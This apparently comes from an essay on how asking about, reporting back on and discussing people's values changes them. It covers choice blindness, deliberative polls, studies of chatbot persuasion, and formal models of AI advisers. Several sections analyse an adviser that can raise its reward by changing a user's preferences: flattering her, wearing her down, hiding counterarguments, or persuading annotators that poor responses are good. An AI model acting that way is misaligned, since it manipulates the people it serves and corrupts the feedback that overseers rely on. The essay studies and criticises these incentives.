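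When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. "Forbidden", for example, had become "permitted", but the ratings were unchanged, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to have strongly supported it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of the statements, including two of the reversed ones, and explain their ratings.

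Sixty-nine per cent of participants failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness". Nobody had argued with the participants or told them what others thought, so neither can explain why they defended the new position. Their reasons also can't have caused the ratings they were explaining, because the participants had never given those ratings.

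Some of them may have had no firm view, or may have misread a complicated sentence. Others may have been reluctant to tell the experimenter that the form was wrong. And a person who sees good arguments on both sides can sincerely argue for either. Ana could probably make a decent case for L or for the parent. The experiment shows that a fluent, sincere explanation is weak evidence of what caused an answer. But people noticed many of the reversals, so their original views had some influence.

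Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the reversals had any later effect. They secretly altered people's answers to questions about political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, while others also gave arguments for them. A week later, both groups' attitudes were still shifted toward the false answers, considerably more so among those who had argued for them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

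These findings cast doubt on the first of the four tests, which asks whether a change survives privacy and delay. The participants' new attitudes lasted a week with no group to sustain them, even though the change began with a trick. But the change may not have been entirely unreasonable. A participant who had to defend a tax she opposed may have thought of a good point in its favour for the first time. Her new view could then rest on a real reason, even though she looked for one only because she was mistaken about what she already believed.

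### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll combines nearly all of these influences. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. The organisers survey a random sample of people and invite them to spend a day or more together. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey questions again.

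In 2019, the organisers of a poll called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn (2021) report that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many policies and came to dislike each other less. A control group answered the same questions before and after the weekend but didn't attend. Comparing the two groups makes it unlikely that the changes came from that month's news or from answering the questions twice, but it can't show which part of the weekend caused them.

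The design reduces some kinds of pressure. Moderators don't ask the groups to reach a verdict, and participants fill in the final questionnaire confidentially, so they have less to gain by pretending to agree. If participants had changed their views mainly to fit in with their table, opinions within each small group should have become more alike. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) looked for this in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs, and found little sign of it. But their test couldn't have detected pressure that pushed every table in the same direction, such as a shared sense that reasonable people at such an event ought to be moderate.

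Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) isolated the effect of discussion in a poll held in New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed two local issues, whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. A randomly chosen half began with the airport and the other half with revenue sharing, and everyone answered questions on both issues before swapping. At that point the two halves had received the same invitation and briefing material, and differed mainly in which issue they had discussed.

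Discussion changed views on revenue sharing much more than views on the airport, which local people had been arguing about for years. We would expect this if participants responded to reasons, since they had probably already heard most of the arguments about the airport. But people with no settled view on revenue sharing would also have been easier to sway by showing them how others voted. Organisers of a future poll could test these explanations by having some groups exchange only unsigned written arguments, while others see only how their members voted.

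## When the one who asks also changes the answer

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the briefing material, the experts and the questions, so they influence the participants before the participants hear one another's views. An investigator who only wants to record Ana's preference has the same problem on a smaller scale, because asking her about the kidney can change what she prefers.

A question draws attention to whatever it mentions. If the form lists years of life and dependants but not waiting time, Ana will probably weigh the first two and overlook the third. The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are identical.

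Answering a question can also change later answers. After people choose between two options, they tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their first preference was weak. Ana might pick L from the first pair for no particular reason, and by the twentieth pair have a habit of favouring years. The investigator would record the habit as a preference she already had. If the investigator then describes this preference to her, she may treat the description as a rule to follow. An adviser who discusses the case with her will give her arguments she didn't have before.

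### False feedback about kidney choices

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of feedback by telling people what an AI had supposedly inferred about their values. The researchers had actually picked the message at random. In the first experiment, 91 Americans chose between two kidney patients in each of ten pairs, then read that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependants. When they faced the same ten pairs again, their choices hardly changed.

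Participants may have settled on a rule during the first ten choices, so in the next two experiments the feedback came before any kidney choices. Every pair offered a choice between a longer life and more dependants. The third experiment attributed some of the feedback to "expert psychologists". The table shows how often, on average, people chose the longer life.

| Feedback | Second experiment (322 people) | Third experiment (369 people) |
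|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependants | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | – | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependants | – | 42% |

(The table leaves out two groups in the second experiment who also said whether they agreed with the feedback. Their results were 56 and 49 per cent.)

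Only the 60 per cent differed significantly from the result without feedback, though the 56 per cent came close (p = 0.056). Feedback about dependants had no clear effect, whichever source it came from. Chan and colleagues write that feedback about life expectancy had some effect in all three experiments, but the first experiment found essentially none. The word "expert" may also have mattered more than whether the source was human. So this is weak evidence that people adopt an AI's description of their values, although participants read only one sentence and didn't have a conversation.

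Still, a random sentence from supposed experts seems to have moved choices by 20 percentage points. A system that reads its guesses back to Ana, like the one in *From Weights to Words*, could therefore make a wrong guess look right. If it told her that she favours years when she doesn't, she might begin to favour them, and her later choices would seem to confirm the guess. Investigators can reduce this risk by collecting some private choices before they give any feedback.

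### Conversations with chatbots

Conversation seems to have a larger effect. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on the language model GPT-4o, one that argued from rules and duties and one from consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged them all again alone.

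The researchers scored each person separately on relying on rules and relying on consequences, since a person can do a lot of both. Right after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, which scored 0.98 higher on consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by about 40 per cent and the second by about a quarter, although the paper's abstract calls the decay slight.

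Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that participants had internalised the principles. But the last test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may only have remembered their conclusions about those cases. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's evaluations of social and political policies, which suggests that participants had learned something more general.

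Each person was assigned a chatbot at random, so the direction in which her moral outlook moved was also a matter of chance. People in both groups may have heard good arguments and followed them carefully. But where the chatbots disagreed, they can't both have brought people closer to the right answer. Someone who hears only one side can therefore respond to reasons and still end up with whatever view her adviser argues for.

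In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again about two weeks later.

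| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 of the same people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| No moral discussion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed ratings toward the middle, where regression to the mean would have moved them anyway. The acts in the last row are an imperfect check for this effect, because high ratings that drifted down could have cancelled out low ones that drifted up. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. A simpler solution would have been to choose the direction at random, as Sun and Yu did with the peer ratings they showed to children.

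The abstract also describes the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. The researchers suggest that AI persuasion may outlast human influence, since conformity typically fades within about three days. But people in conformity experiments often learn only what others think, whereas this chatbot argued with its participants. A fair comparison would give a human adviser the same instructions and amount of time.

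There is similar evidence about political and factual beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two studies. In the first (Salvi et al., 2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when given basic demographic information about people. That figure doesn't measure how long the changes lasted. In the second (Costello et al., 2024), short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Those changes may have lasted because people had learned facts, since conspiracy theories are mostly factual claims.

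### An adviser that can change its own score

Suppose that an AI system's job is to satisfy Ana's preferences. If it can also change them, it has two ways to succeed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. In standard reinforcement learning, a system takes actions to collect as much reward as possible, and a fixed function determines the reward for each action. Carroll and colleagues let the function vary with θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions:

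reward = R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the system's action and *s*′ is the state that follows. The action also affects θ, so it helps determine which function evaluates the next action.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, *H* rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2). Doing nothing is worth 0, so a system that maximises this total will convert him if it plans for three rounds or more. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive.

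A system that plans only one step ahead can also influence people badly. Clickbait, for example, wins attention immediately and costs trust only later.

We can't conclude from the formula that the original Bob is right. We could replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he dreads but would come to love, and all the numbers could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that influence can seem desirable in a different story with identical mathematics.

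### From −5 to +8

Suppose an AI adviser helps Ana's ward draft its rules. One proposal would give parents of young children priority for kidney transplants. On a scale where keeping the current rules scores 0, Ana rates the proposal −5. The adviser correctly predicts that after a month of conversations she would rate it +8. It can leave the matter alone, or persuade her and help the ward adopt the rule.

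| Rating the adviser uses | Score for persuading Ana and adopting the rule | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| Her present one | −5 | Leave the matter alone |
| Her later one | +8 | Persuade her |
| The average | (−5 + 8) / 2 = +1.5 | Persuade her |

Using the present rating respects what Ana thinks now, but it can also keep her from changing her mind. If she has never considered what children go through when a parent dies, the adviser has a reason not to mention it. And if a colleague changed her mind, an adviser still using the old rating would have a reason to talk her out of her new view. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that relying on initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him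 to become one, although he will then hate being a poet.

Using the later rating allows for Ana learning, but it also justifies any persuasion that works. The adviser could flatter her, wear her down or hide the case for L, and her eventual +8 would still count in the adviser's favour. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, where a model can be rewarded for persuading annotators that a poor response was good.

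The adviser can control half of the average because it can change Ana's later rating. Any later rating above +5 will outweigh her −5, so an adviser that expected to bring her only to +4 would have a reason to push harder. The result also depends on the weights, which are open to dispute. If the later rating has weight *w*, the score is 8*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 13*w* − 5, which is positive whenever *w* is above about 0.38. If the weights depend on how long Ana holds each view, the adviser can improve the score by persuading her sooner.

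Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a system may influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Ana's −5 would therefore rule out the influence. The test would protect her from manipulation, but it would also stop the adviser from telling her something true and important that she would rather not consider. They accept that in many settings only inaction would pass the test.

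### Past and future selves

People face a version of this problem even without an adviser. Strohmaier and Messerli ask how someone can rationally choose a course of study if the course may change which career she wants. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers that one should weigh the values of one's past, present and future selves together.

Suppose Ana would have rated the new rule +2 when she was a student. If she gives her past self a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.5 and her future self 0.3, the total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) + 0.3 × 8 = +0.3, narrowly in favour of the rule. If she moves 0.1 of the weight from her future self to her present self, the total falls to −1.0. Whether the total favours the rule therefore depends on weights that people could reasonably set differently. An adviser that can choose which future self Ana becomes can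 also change the total by choosing that self's rating.

Giving weight to a person's later selves makes sense when choosing a career, because they will all have to live with the choice. But a rule about kidneys mainly affects patients, and their claims don't get stronger because Ana will one day feel more enthusiastic about it. She has a reason to give weight to her future rating only if she expects to understand the question better by then.

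A person may be unable to judge a change in her values before it happens. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also change what she values. Paul's best-known examples are having a child and becoming a vampire. Everyone who has become a vampire may recommend it, but they are judging it by the values they have as vampires.

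Suppose Ana's colleague Carla is about to have her first child. She could ask other parents how their views on kidney patients changed, and an AI system could summarise thousands of their answers. If most now favour parents, Carla can predict that she probably will too. But she won't know whether parents notice something that other people miss or have merely become partial to people like themselves.

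### Two proposals from July 2026

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences change, and not just to satisfy the preferences people have at one moment. They describe a person's preferences in layers, from passing wants to practical goals, commitments and general values. A system may try to improve the person's well-being, but only within five limits:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers.
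- When the person looks back at the end, she should approve of how things went.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast compared with some baseline, such as what would have happened without the system or with a human tutor.
- Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits would rule out some bad advisers, but they leave Ana's case unsettled. Once she is at +8, she will probably approve of how she got there, so the second limit has the same weakness as using her later rating. An adviser that told her only true stories about bereaved children might satisfy the fourth. The third would probably forbid moving her rapidly from −5 to +8, but it could also forbid a good teacher from doing so. As written, the third limit compares the person's *expected* preferences with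 and without the system. An adviser equally likely to move Ana up or down 6 points would leave her expected rating the same, so it wouldn't count as influencing her.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and leave open how to measure the layers of a person's preferences, what baseline to use and how much change to allow. They show that one can write limits on influence mathematically. To apply them, a system would have to track several of these layers over time, but investigators have trouble establishing even one preference between two patients.

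Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are concerned with assistants that hold people back. In their model, V is a user's values, M is her assistant's record of them, and E is the set of values that would suit current social conditions best. In the simplest case, E moves at a steady velocity *v*, and

change in V = α(M − V) + *w*(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from the world at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its record of her preferences at rate λ. The assistant also pulls her toward that record with strength α. This resembles the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where a person is pulled back toward her starting point, except that here she is pulled toward the assistant's record, which slowly changes to match her preferences.

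When V, M and E are all moving at the same velocity, the record trails the user by *v*/λ, so it pulls her back by α*v*/λ. Her distance behind E is then

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

With the paper's default settings of *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user who feels no pull from her assistant stays 20 steps behind. She stays 40 steps behind if α is 0.1, and 120 steps behind if α is 0.5. In simulations with 1,000 users, a stronger pull also slowed recovery after a sudden change in social conditions. When users' values also shaped E, the pull slowed change in society as a whole.

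In the model, an assistant can slow moral change without arguing for anything, just by reflecting people's past values back at them. But the people are simulated, so the model can't be used to measure how strong this effect is in real life. It also assumes that E is the right position. If the ward drifted toward favouring rich patients, Ana's resistance would count in the model as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish good changes in norms from harmful ones, and that an anchor to older values can sometimes protect people.

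They suggest that an assistant should influence its user less, and update its record faster, when the user falls far behind E. To do that, the assistant would need to know E or have some substitute for it. On Ana's ward, that would mean knowing how much children ought to count.

### Whether any adviser can be neutral

Kanwal and Tran argue that a system that structures people's interactions is never neutral. They seem to be right if neutrality means having no influence. Somebody has to decide which consideration Ana hears first, whether to mention waiting time and when to end the conversation. An adviser that stays silent leaves her to be influenced by her colleagues, who aren't neutral either.

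But an adviser could influence Ana and still be impartial between L and the parent. It would have to argue just as hard for L if the facts about the two patients were swapped. The chatbots that Teng and colleagues used would fail this test, because their instructions fixed the direction of persuasion before the conversation began. An adviser that made the best case for each patient, in random order, would come closer to being impartial.

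Even this adviser would have to decide which considerations are worth presenting, though it could be open about its decision. Suppose some people think that a patient who has donated money to the hospital should get priority. If the adviser presents their case alongside the others, it treats their view as respectable, though many people consider it corrupt. If it leaves their case out, it takes a side against them.

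An investigator can measure some of these effects. Some staff could record a private answer before they talk to the adviser, while others answer only afterwards, and the investigator could randomise which patient's case each person hears first. If people tend to favour whichever patient came first, the procedure has produced part of their preference. Even if the order makes no difference, the adviser's choice of considerations may have influenced everyone in the same way. To find out, the investigator would need a second adviser with a different list of considerations.
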